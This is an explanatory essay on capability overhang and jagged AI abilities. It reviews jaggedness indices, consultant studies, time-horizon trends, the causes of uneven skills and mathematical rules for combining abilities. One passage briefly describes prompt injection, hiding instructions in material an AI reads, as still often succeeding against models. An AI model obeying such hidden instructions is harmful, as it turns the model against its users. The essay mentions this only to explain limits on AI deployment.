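# Capability overhang from jagged AI abilities: how fixing a weak spot could release strengths an AI already has

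## What is a capability overhang, and what does "jagged" mean?

A capability overhang is an ability that an AI system already has but can't yet put to much use, because something else it needs is missing. People who study the future of AI use the idea to ask how quickly a system's effects could grow. If most of what a job requires is already in place, one modest improvement could have a large effect.

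In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of reasons to expect sudden jumps in AI, the forecasting research group AI Impacts describes a hypothetical self-driving car that notices bicycles much better than human drivers do. The same car might handle another part of driving badly, such as icy roads, and it would not be allowed to drive alone until its worst skill was safe. Until then, its skill with bicycles would protect hardly anyone. Once engineers fixed the problem with ice, cyclists would benefit from an ability the car might have had for years. Nobody has measured a car like this, and AI Impacts brings up the example to dispute the "uneven skills" argument that rests on it.

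### Ability profiles, weak spots and human level

A system's ability profile describes how strong each of its abilities is compared with people's. A profile is jagged when the gaps between its strong and weak abilities are large compared with those in a typical person's profile. A weak spot is an ability so poor that it stops the system from completing tasks its other abilities could handle. Many poor abilities are not weak spots because the system's tasks don't depend on them. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to recognise birdsong to complete a journey.

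People differ so much in ability that "human level" is meaningful only for a specific task and reference group, such as the median adult, the working professional or the top expert. A program that drafts contracts better than the median adult may still draft them worse than any practising lawyer.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way of putting numbers on all this. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, take a model's score x on a task, subtract the average μ of the human reference group, and divide by that group's standard deviation σ:

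z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 2 means the model scores two standard deviations above the human average. The paper then cuts off any value beyond a chosen limit (3 in either direction in its example) and defines a jaggedness index J as the standard deviation of the resulting scores across tasks. A model that is equally good or equally bad at every task has a J of zero.

Their worked example uses two tasks. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24, which gives a z of 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it solved 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which gives a z of −1.02 and a J of 1.50 across the two tasks. The later Gemini 3 Pro has z values of 2.29 and 0.47, and its J is 0.91. J fell because the newer model gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles. Its gain of 0.3 in mathematics, already the stronger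 task, would have raised J slightly on its own.

Two tasks give a very limited profile, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. They also use different reference groups for the two tasks, comparing the model with contest entrants, whom they treat as experts, in mathematics and with people in general on the puzzles. A score of zero is therefore a much higher standard in mathematics. The cut-off keeps the index from becoming extreme on tasks where a model is far better than people, or where no person can do the task at all. But it also gives a model three standard deviations above the average the same score as one thirty above, which discards the information most relevant to how far ahead an AI's hidden strengths might be.

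No person is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues compare models with an aggregate of people. They call a model smooth when its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones. A system can therefore reach human level on average while having a profile of abilities that no human has.

### The study behind the phrase "jagged frontier"

The term "jagged" comes from a study of management consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group to test how GPT-4, then the most capable model available, affected the work of skilled professionals. The 758 participants made up about 7% of the firm's individual contributors. In one experiment, 385 consultants developed new product ideas across 18 realistic tasks, all within GPT-4's abilities. In a second, the other 373 solved a business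 problem using figures and interview notes, a task the researchers had picked and judged to be beyond the model.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI to set a baseline, and was then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. On the 18 tasks within the model's capabilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants who scored below average on the baseline task improved on their own baseline by 43%, and the others by 17%. But on the task beyond the model's capabilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it.

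Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The working paper appeared in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the peer-reviewed version in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) from Harvard's D^3. The study's results are out of date as evidence about today's systems. It also measured people working with a model, so the 19-point loss reflects both GPT-4's failure on the problem and the consultants' failure to notice it. The researchers chose a single task to represent everything outside the frontier, so the result shows that such tasks existed but not how many there were.

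The frontier has since moved. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, writes in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that difficult mathematics has gone from a famous weakness to a strength. Memory has barely improved, and language models still do not permanently learn new tasks.

### Four kinds of overhang

"Jagged" describes the shape of a profile. "Overhang" describes something going unused, and writers have applied the word to at least four different things.

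The oldest kind of overhang is a hardware overhang, which exists when computing power has run ahead of the software that could exploit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued along these lines in 2008, and the wiki entry *AI Takeoff* lists "large resources overhangs" among his reasons for expecting a very fast rise of AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk that he and Carl Shulman had given, explains the idea plainly. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later brought it to a wider public.

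If hardware is what holds AI back, the argument goes, the first human-level AI will run on the largest machine its builders can afford. They will have little left over for more copies, and the AI will grow only as fast as hardware does. If the missing piece is instead an insight about software, chips will keep improving for years after they could run a human-level AI. When the insight arrives, its discoverers can run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg concluded that pessimists about software should expect AI to arrive late and abruptly. AI Impacts objects that all software is easy to copy. A new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already runs on the same machines, so copying can enlarge a jump that has some other cause but can hardly create one. That seems right, but it leaves open the possibility that the other cause is a repaired weak spot. If a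 system gained its last missing ability when thousands of suitable machines were already available, it would release both kinds of overhang together.

An elicitation overhang is unused ability inside a trained model. Elicitation means getting more out of the model through prompts, tools, extra computing time or light further training. Much of it happens in the harness (also called a scaffold), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues noticed in 2023 that developers did not supply the best ways of using their models, and that users found these by trial and error and shared them on forums. Mollick describes a team of researchers who used careful prompts and supporting software to get GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence, in two days. The team estimated that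 the same work would take people about twelve work-years. Mollick gives no figure for the same model without that support, so the case illustrates elicitation but doesn't show how much it contributed to the result.

The reviews also show how an elicitation overhang can run into a weak spot. The system could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, yet a human expert still had to deal with them before anyone could rely on the whole. (Whether a missing email account is a weak ability or just a missing tool is a fair question, and real cases often blur the two.)

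In a third use of the word, the overhang is AI ability that people aren't using. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using "capability overhang" this way by January 2026, and defined it in three different ways that month. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) defines it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

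These are different quantities, and OpenAI's number fits only Osborne's version. OpenAI measured the use of what it calls "thinking capabilities" by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile consumed seven times as many as the median user. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as many per person as the lagging ones. Both ratios compare users with other users, so they don't measure how far even the heaviest user falls short of what the model could do, a limitation that OpenAI concedes in a footnote. When its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that frontier users draw on "seven times the amount of intelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported, she was treating a measure of effort as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI also has a product to sell,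 and its report promotes a programme aimed at governments.

The same report uses time horizons to show that ability is growing faster than use. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The report puts the horizon at about one minute in 2022 and more than 30 minutes by January 2026 for tasks that models complete "reliably", but it doesn't give a success rate for that word, so the figures are hard to compare with others. Its usage data are more concrete. Among people who used a paid ChatGPT Enterprise account every month, 19% had never tried data analysis and 12% had never tried search. For these people the usage overhang and the elicitation overhang coincide, because they have never used an available tool that would get more out of the model.

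In the remaining kind of overhang, a weak spot holds back other strengths, as in the car example. From here on, "capability overhang" has this meaning unless stated otherwise. Mollick's essay comes close to describing it. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, who used it for the one problem that keeps a whole system from advancing. For more than a year, Mollick writes, models had been able to read a book and decide what belonged on each slide of a deck, but they had to build the slides by writing computer code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw an entire slide as a picture, and models could use their existing ability to summarise to produce presentable decks. This is one user's judgement of his own trials, and he admits that the images have flaws and that nobody can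 yet edit the slides. The example still shows the mechanism clearly, though it overlaps with elicitation, because the language model was already capable and the change was in the tool it worked with.

Some strengths are held back by obstacles outside the AI, so no improvement in its own abilities would release them. Mollick points out that an AI that finds promising drugs ten times faster still has to wait for clinical trials, which in turn have to wait for patients.

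The weak-spot argument seems to have no standard statement that supporters and critics both work from. Its parts come from several authors, who use other names for it and mostly do not accept the whole argument. AI Impacts argues that a system good enough to replace a person at every part of a task will be much better than that person at some parts, but rejects the inference that this leads to a sudden jump. Mollick describes how fixing a weak spot can release existing strengths, but adds that every sudden advance so far has left new gaps for people to fill. Morris and colleagues describe the jagged profile of abilities. They also hypothesize that systems with more even abilities might have little effect on employment until they become cheaper than people for the same performance, and then replace them quickly.

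### How far above, and how suddenly

Together, these pieces make two claims that people often conflate. The first is that once the last weak spot is fixed, the system will be far above human level in much of what it does. The second is that the effects of this superiority will appear abruptly.

To judge how sudden an advance is, AI Impacts looks for discontinuities, where a measure of progress jumps well above its past trend, and expresses the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. By this method, a jump in computer chess ratings in 2007 equaled a little over five years of progress. The size of a jump depends on which measure is used. In the car example, the number of journeys without a human driver could jump from zero within a week while the number of cyclists killed kept falling at its earlier rate.

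Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose carmakers had spent years selling the bicycle detector as a warning system for human drivers. When the car first drove alone, it would be far better with bicycles than the median driver, but cyclists would notice little change because they already had most of the benefit. AI Impacts makes the same point about navigation, where human drivers already rely on computers. Now suppose instead that all of a car's skills match the median driver's except one, which is worse, and a software update fixes that one overnight. The car's arrival on the roads would be abrupt, but it would drive only as well as the median driver.

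## How do AI abilities differ in shape from human abilities, and why?

### What the general factor does and doesn't show

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be quick at arithmetic and to spot the rule behind a row of shapes. The Algorithmic Bridge's essay *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* traces this observation to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who suggested in 1904 that a single underlying quantity explains it. Psychologists call that quantity the general factor, or g.

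*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as memory and visual processing, and divides those into narrow ones, such as repeating a short list. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities behind many correlated scores.

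Human abilities share a general factor, but people can still be much better at some things than others. A gifted pianist may be hopeless at tax law, and years of practice widen initial differences. Suppose scores on two tests each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r across the population. The gap between a person's two scores then has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)), which is 1 for an illustrative correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, the average gap is about 0.8, and roughly one person in 370 has a gap of 3 or more.

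In the previous section's worked example, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in contest mathematics and visual puzzles was 3.01. The comparison is loose, but the gap would probably have been wider if the mathematics score had been measured against the general public, as the puzzle score was, instead of against contest entrants.

AI benchmark scores correlate too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI abilities rise with the computing power spent on initial training. This correlation means that systems that do better on one test tend to do better on others. Each system could still be stronger in some abilities than in others, so its abilities needn't reach human level together.

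Three imaginary models, each larger than the last, score −1, 1 and 3 in mathematics and −4, −3 and −2 in long-range planning, measured in standard deviations from the human average. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, since planning rises by 1 for every 2 points in mathematics. Yet the gap between a model's two scores grows from 3 to 4 to 5. Subtracting the same amount from every model's planning score would leave the correlation unchanged, so a weakness that all the models share equally doesn't affect it.

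### Ten scores for two models

To find out whether a model's abilities are uneven, researchers have to measure many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They divide 100 points equally among ten broad abilities, then divide each ability's points among narrower ones. Mathematics, for instance, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A human grader gives the model example tasks and the best available tests, then decides which points it has earned.

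| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
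| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what recent experience taught | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored facts fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for memory storage because they could not retain information from one day to the next. The tests used ordinary requests, such as summarising the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. The low speed scores are partly due to the test design. Both models read, write and calculate quickly, but most of the ten speed tests involve images, sounds or moving a pointer.

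GPT-5's average score is more than double GPT-4's, but its scores are no more even across the ten abilities. Their standard deviation, calculated from the scores above, rose from 2.7 points to 3.1. In the two-task example from Morris and colleagues, however, Google's newer model had more even scores than its predecessor. Whether models are becoming more even therefore depends on which abilities people measure and how they score them.

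The ten-domain score reveals weaknesses much better than strengths. A system earns full marks in mathematics once it has mastered the listed school and college subjects, and it can't earn more by proving new theorems, so the score is a poor guide to how far above people a model might be. A score of 100% represents mastery of everything on the list, which is more than a typical graduate could achieve. The paper gives no scores for actual people, whose profiles would also have weak spots. It warns that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

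The scores, including the 57% total, date from October 2025, and no full set of ten for a 2026 model appears to be public. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes adding the missing human comparison by testing people and AI systems on ten cognitive faculties and reporting, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperforms. Evaluators would also report the uncertainty of each estimate, because a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task. So far the proposal's profiles describe hypothetical systems.

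Any such profile also depends on its categories. Morris and colleagues compare three kinds. There are only ten to twenty cognitive abilities, which is a manageable number, but a high score on a memory test may not predict useful work. Practical skills are closer to what employers want, but there are too many to show at a glance. One American database lists 232 work activities, and a European one lists about 14,000 skills. A profile could also use the economic tasks that people use AI for, but it would always be out of date. The choice of categories matters to the overhang argument because a broad category can hide a weak spot. A model with a good average for "office work" might still be unable to find the latest version of a file.

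### Task length as a common scale

Time horizons are another way to compare different abilities, because they measure all of them in hours of human work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, first measured horizons on software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. The length of task that models complete successfully 50% of the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addresses the limitation that nearly all of those tasks involved computing.

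METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in time horizons in other fields, but at different levels. In a preliminary version of the comparison, horizons for science questions, contest mathematics, video understanding, self-driving and software were in roughly the same range, while those for operating a computer through its screen were about 100 times shorter. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

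Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people solved about 73% of the simple computer tasks in a benchmark called OSWorld, taking a median of about 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems at the time solved a little over 40%. Yet other AI systems could already find a fact in texts that most people would need days to read. The computer-use scores are now old and show only how large the gap once was.

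Multiplying by 100 takes between six and seven doublings, so an ability with a horizon 100 times shorter than another's is almost four years behind if its horizon doubles every seven months, and a little over two years behind if it doubles every four months. If both abilities grow at the same rate, the stronger one's horizon will always be 100 times longer, so the profile never becomes smoother on this scale. The weaker one will still pass any particular length of task a few years after the stronger one did.

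Models and people also differ in how their success falls off as tasks get longer. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, compare the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If a system runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

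where λ is the risk per minute. The 80% length is then 0.22/λ and the 50% length is 0.69/λ, a ratio of 0.32. Early models such as GPT-3 came close to that ratio. From GPT-4 onwards it has been about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04.

If a system's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, its success rate falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become about three times longer. For recent models, the same drop occurs when tasks are about five times longer, and for people, about 25 times longer. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people decline more slowly because they notice and repair their own mistakes and keep learning during a task. If a person and a model both complete ten-hour tasks half the time, the model reaches 80% on tasks of about two hours, but the person reaches it only on tasks of about 24 minutes. The model is therefore more reliable than the person on short tasks but less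 reliable on very long ones.

According to Mineault and colleagues, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, from four minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio hardly changed. They conclude that newer models make fewer mistakes per step but are no better at recovering from them. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the value for Mythos may be unreliable, but the ratio was also steady across the earlier models.

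### Where the unevenness comes from

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner contrasts fields where this is possible with business strategy, where nobody may know for years whether a decision was good. She also gives the example of planning children's summer camps, which requires a parent to fit together dates, reviews, friends and several children's wishes. The task doesn't take great intellect, but it's hard to write a program that scores the answer.

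Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable problems may make models more jagged by improving particular skills, and that a different mix of data in the initial training may make them less jagged. They raise both as possibilities to investigate.

Mineault and colleagues trace the weak abilities to missing data. Models learn mostly from what people have written and recorded, and a finished text shows little of the thinking behind it. Someone who realises halfway through a job that the approach is wrong usually deletes the bad start before publishing. Their examples of poorly recorded abilities include monitoring one's own thinking (metacognition), changing strategy, and lifelong learning.

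To illustrate this, they asked three leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote working code for a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might find difficult, but they often filled the app with impossible positions. In one, Black was already in check although it was White's turn. The program had loaded a chess library that could have tested the positions, but the model didn't use it for that. The paper offers this as an example of a good programmer who forgets to check the work, and predicts that later models will fix this particular failure.

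Mineault and colleagues draw their wider evidence from two surveys. One found that large sets of brain recordings concentrate on vision and language, which AI handles well. The other found that the test suites that leading developers publish contain little that tests the neglected abilities. These findings fit the claim that models become good at what people measure, but don't establish it. Vision and language may be easier both to record and to learn, in which case the shortage of data on other abilities would result from their difficulty rather than cause it. Their proposed remedy, training models on brain activity and records of how people think, would test the claim if someone tried it on a large scale.

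Language models fail to learn from experience for a more direct reason. Their training normally ends before anyone uses them, and conversations don't change them. Users can give a model long documents or notes from earlier sessions, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that become costly and eventually fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated knowledge. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, still lists learning beyond the length of one conversation among the large open problems. It adds that many researchers are working on this problem within present methods, so solving it may require only an added component, not a new kind of AI.

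Even a model with an excellent memory needs access to the facts. Toner points out that a programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model, because code is already text. But a colleague of hers who manages the finances at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, relies on much that is not written down. Some of the official guidance is out of date, several awkward websites each handle a different part of the job, and she has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to phone or email. METR similarly notes that a time horizon of eight hours corresponds to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours, which may be far less than an experienced employee would do.

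Other difficulties depend on whether anyone wants the AI to fail, so the same model can be ready for a laboratory but not for an army. A scientist using AI for research has no such opponents, while a shop assistant bot on the open web faces hostile customers and hackers. Some of them use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read. Toner says that models have become harder to trick but that a determined attacker still often succeeds, and that this is already holding back the use of AI agents.

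Physical work is another gap, and Toner thinks people separate it too neatly from cognitive work. Robots can already mix powders and measure the results in some branches of materials science. Her husband, a chemist, works with equipment that he builds, breaks and rebuilds. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, so the advice would count as "cognitive" by the usual definition. She doubts that an AI could give equally good advice without decades of handling such equipment. This is her judgement about one laboratory, but it shows why a list of tasks that people can do remotely may overstate what an AI could do.

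These causes need different fixes. Missing rewards, data and memory limit the model's abilities. A badly documented office or a hostile website may stop a capable model from being useful, and organising the office better could help as much as improving the model. Improving the AI itself releases its other strengths only when the weak spot is in the model's own abilities.

### A model of uneven training effort

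Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to turn the explanation into mathematics. Training changes a model's internal settings in many small steps, each chosen to reduce its errors. They treat the total size of these steps as a limited budget B, and work out what share of each step pushes on ability i. Adding up the shares over the whole of training gives Wᵢ, the effort spent on that ability, and the efforts together use up the budget:

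W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ = B

They measure jaggedness as the variance of the gains that the m abilities make during training. (This is a different quantity from the index of Morris and colleagues, which compares finished models with people.) Their main theorem states that uneven effort produces uneven gains:

J ≥ α² · Var(W) − K

Here α is the least improvement that a unit of effort produces, and K is an error term that shrinks as the training steps get smaller. A second result is that, with a fixed budget, more effort on one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities overlap. Shu and Wei describe the overlap with a coupling number between −1 and 1. For example, training an AI in mathematics also improves its programming if the coupling between the two is positive, and damages it if the coupling is negative.

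The results depend on strong assumptions. Each ability must change smoothly as the settings change, training must never reduce any of the abilities under study, and the improvement per unit of effort must stay within fixed limits. The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and it may not be enough to prove the theorem. Suppose a unit of effort raises mathematics by two points but planning by only one, and training spends one unit on mathematics and two on planning. Both abilities gain two points, so J is zero even though the effort was uneven. The stated assumptions seem to allow this case, but the formula, with α equal to 1 and no error term, requires J to be at least 0.25.

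The general mechanism can hold even if the bound is flawed. Shu and Wei predict that making a model larger while keeping a narrow training goal will improve it broadly but leave it uneven. They also predict that adding explicit goals for neglected abilities, such as planning, will revive those abilities. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test either prediction. If the second is right, some weak spots persist because developers haven't yet put much effort into fixing them, and those could disappear quickly once developers do.

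### Will growth close the gaps?

The Algorithmic Bridge describes two rival pictures of the future. In a sketch by the writer Tomas Pueyo, a circle represents everything a human job requires, and AI is an irregular blob inside it. As the blob grows, some parts extend beyond the circle, and eventually it covers the whole circle and much more. The data scientist Colin Fraser replied with a star whose points grow longer as AI improves, while the valleys between them stay deep, so it never covers the circle.

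The two pictures differ on whether a capability overhang would be released. In Pueyo's, the last gap closes when other abilities already reach far outside the circle. Fraser's shows the gap staying open, so the strengths that depend on the missing ability remain unused. Neither drawing is evidence, so choosing between them requires looking at what has happened to actual weaknesses.

Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that people who expect AI to improve only at what it already does well are predicting a break with the recent trend. In 2021, AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic and could write only short pieces of code. By August 2026, it was writing software on its own and settling old mathematical conjectures, mostly by finding counterexamples. The author doesn't claim to know which skills will come next, but wouldn't be surprised if robots outperformed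 the best human electricians by 2029.

The history is accurate, but the chosen examples favour the conclusion. Computers can check answers most easily in arithmetic, programming and mathematics, so on Toner's account rapid progress was to be expected there. That progress is weak evidence about event planning or grant administration. The ten-domain scores are a somewhat fairer test because they include abilities that nobody picked to make this point. In the about two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, hearing rose from 0 to 6 and vision from 0 to 4, while memory storage stayed at 0.

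Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive in the near term. But she objects to forecasts that skip the period in between. She mentions the "drop-in remote worker", an imagined AI that can take over an employee's job without any changes at the office, and the hope that automated AI research will repair every remaining weakness. She says these views might turn out to be right, but much will depend on the order in which abilities arrive and how long each one takes. She compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature eventually evens out but swirling patches of hot and cold last for a long time.

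Morris and colleagues share her expectation that unevenness will last. They also present the opposing view that a sufficiently advanced AI could teach itself any ability it lacked, which would make today's jagged profiles temporary.

Much of this disagreement comes from using different measures. If lagging and leading abilities grow at the same rate, as METR's comparison suggests for several fields, then the profile stays uneven, as Toner says, but each weakness still passes the level a given job needs, as the optimists say. The overhang argument requires only that weaknesses pass that level. The remaining disagreement is about abilities that haven't yet shown a comparable trend, such as lasting memory and laboratory know-how. If one of these stays flat while everything else doubles, more and more ability will go unused because of it.

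### Does "jagged" only mean "unlike us"?

A critic could accept every measurement so far and still object to the word "jagged". Morris and colleagues admit that jaggedness is a human-centred idea. Their method measures each score against the human average, so the average person scores zero on every test, however bad people are at the task, and the human profile is flat by definition.

Fraser's final drawing makes the same point by turning the human circle into another star. The Algorithmic Bridge attributes the human shape to evolution, which made people good at reading faces and handling objects but poor at probability and slow at arithmetic. The essay suggests that people would seem very uneven by a bat's standards because they walk into walls in the dark.

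It would help to have a measure of AI ability that doesn't involve people. Genewein and colleagues use one for theoretical purposes, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an AI's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and they note that two systems with similar scores can have very different profiles of abilities. They also say that progress on actual sets of tasks may well be uneven even though the ideal measure rises smoothly with computing power. Leaving people out of the measure therefore doesn't remove the unevenness, and it doesn't settle which tasks a fair profile should include.

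One kind of unevenness appears when a model is compared with itself on nearly the same task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are very good on average but unreliable in ways that are hard to foresee. A small change in the wording, length or layout of a request can turn a right answer into a wrong one. People have such lapses too, so the difference between them and AI is one of degree, but a user can observe this unevenness without deciding whose abilities are normal.

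The objection is right about some uses of the word "jagged". A high jaggedness index doesn't prove that an AI is defective or immature, and a future AI could be extremely useful without ever acquiring a human profile of abilities. The objection also shows that every number so far depends on the choice of reference group and tasks, and that changing either would give the same model a different shape.

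Whether a gap in an AI's abilities is a weak spot depends more on what a task requires than on how the AI compares with the average human. People designed most jobs around what people can do, so a single job often requires a combination of abilities that is common in people but rare in machines. An accountant, for example, must calculate correctly and also remember what the client asked for last month. An AI that calculates flawlessly but forgets the client's request can't do the whole job.

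## Why would fixing one weak ability release the strong ones?

The benefit of a better memory to the accountant's AI depends on how the job combines memory and calculation. If clients paid for each correct sum separately, the AI would already be useful, and a better memory would add little. But if one forgotten instruction makes a whole set of accounts worthless, a better memory could turn a useless system into an excellent one.

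### Five ways to combine two abilities

Suppose abilities are scored so that a working professional has a 1, and an AI has a 100 in one ability and a 0.1 in another. If its developers raise the weaker ability to 1 while the stronger one stays the same, the AI's overall performance depends on how the two abilities combine.

| Rule | Before | After | A task that roughly fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50.05 | 50.5 | Answering a queue of unrelated questions, half of them on each subject |
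| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 3.2 | 10 | Hunting for software bugs, where the yield is the number of tests times the chance that each finds something |
| Harmonic mean | 0.2 | 2.0 | One worker reading documents and then filling in forms |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 1 | One team writing code while another reviews it |
| Gate that opens at 1 | 0 | 100 | Driving alone, where skill with cyclists counts only once the car is safe on ice |

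In the harmonic case, the numbers are speeds. A professional spends an hour reading and an hour on the forms. The AI reads everything in 36 seconds but needs ten hours for the forms, so it takes about five times as long as the professional. Once it handles forms at the professional's speed, it finishes in just over an hour, about twice as fast as the professional.

The minimum applies when separate workers do the two parts and can't help each other. If one group of AI agents writes code and another reviews it, the slower group determines how many changes they finish per day. A single worker doing both parts could use the time saved on writing to review, so the harmonic mean would apply instead.

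Under the minimum, the repair improves the result tenfold, but only to the professional's level. The result would still be 1 even if the stronger ability were at a million. Under the average, the result is very high after the repair, but it was almost as high before, so the weak ability wasn't limiting it much. A large advantage over people that appears only after the repair requires either a gate or partial substitution, where a strength makes up for some of a weakness, as in the geometric mean.

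Writers on jagged AI often mix these rules. In One Useful Thing, Mollick writes that "a system is only as functional as its worst components", which describes a minimum. He later says in the same essay that when a bottleneck breaks, everything behind it comes flooding through, which describes a gate. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its horsepower, but their total score across ten abilities amounts to an average. The engine comparison doesn't support the view that an AI will be far above people once its last weak spot is gone, because if that part becomes only adequate, it will still limit the whole engine to that level.

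A weak ability plausibly acts as a gate when improving it beyond an adequate level would add nothing. An AI that misreads figures on a tax form produces worthless returns. Once it reads every figure correctly, its reading can't get more accurate, and the quality of the return depends on its knowledge of tax law. In Mollick's slide decks, likewise, a summary is useless on an illegible slide, but making a legible slide slightly prettier hardly helps. In negotiation, by contrast, an AI that bargains only as well as the median professional will get median terms, however well it understands the contract.

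### From average to minimum in one formula

All the rules in the table except the gate belong to one family, called generalised means. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses this family to rescore the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the result is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. It is 1 for the average and −1 for the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity.

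When p is zero or more, a sufficiently strong ability can raise the result to any level, even if another ability stays weak. When p is below zero, the result cannot exceed n^(−1/p) times the weakest ability. For two abilities and a p of −1, that limit is twice the weaker ability, which is why the harmonic mean in the table stays just below 2.

Fourati gives GPT-5 an average of 58%, one point more than the published total, and a geometric mean of 16%. GPT-4 gets 27% and 0%. Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in long-term memory storage, from 0 to 30%. With the ten scores from the previous section, that change raises the average from 57% to 60%, the geometric mean from about 15% to 54%, and the harmonic mean from almost zero to 49%. The same improvement in one ability out of ten can therefore look small or very large, depending on which mean is used.

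The simulated gain from fixing GPT-5's memory is so large partly because of how the calculation handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny floor value. GPT-5's reported score of 16% is consistent with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5 would score about 39%, and the gain from fixing its memory would be far smaller. Nobody knows which floor better reflects GPT-5's memory, and we can't tell from a score of zero.

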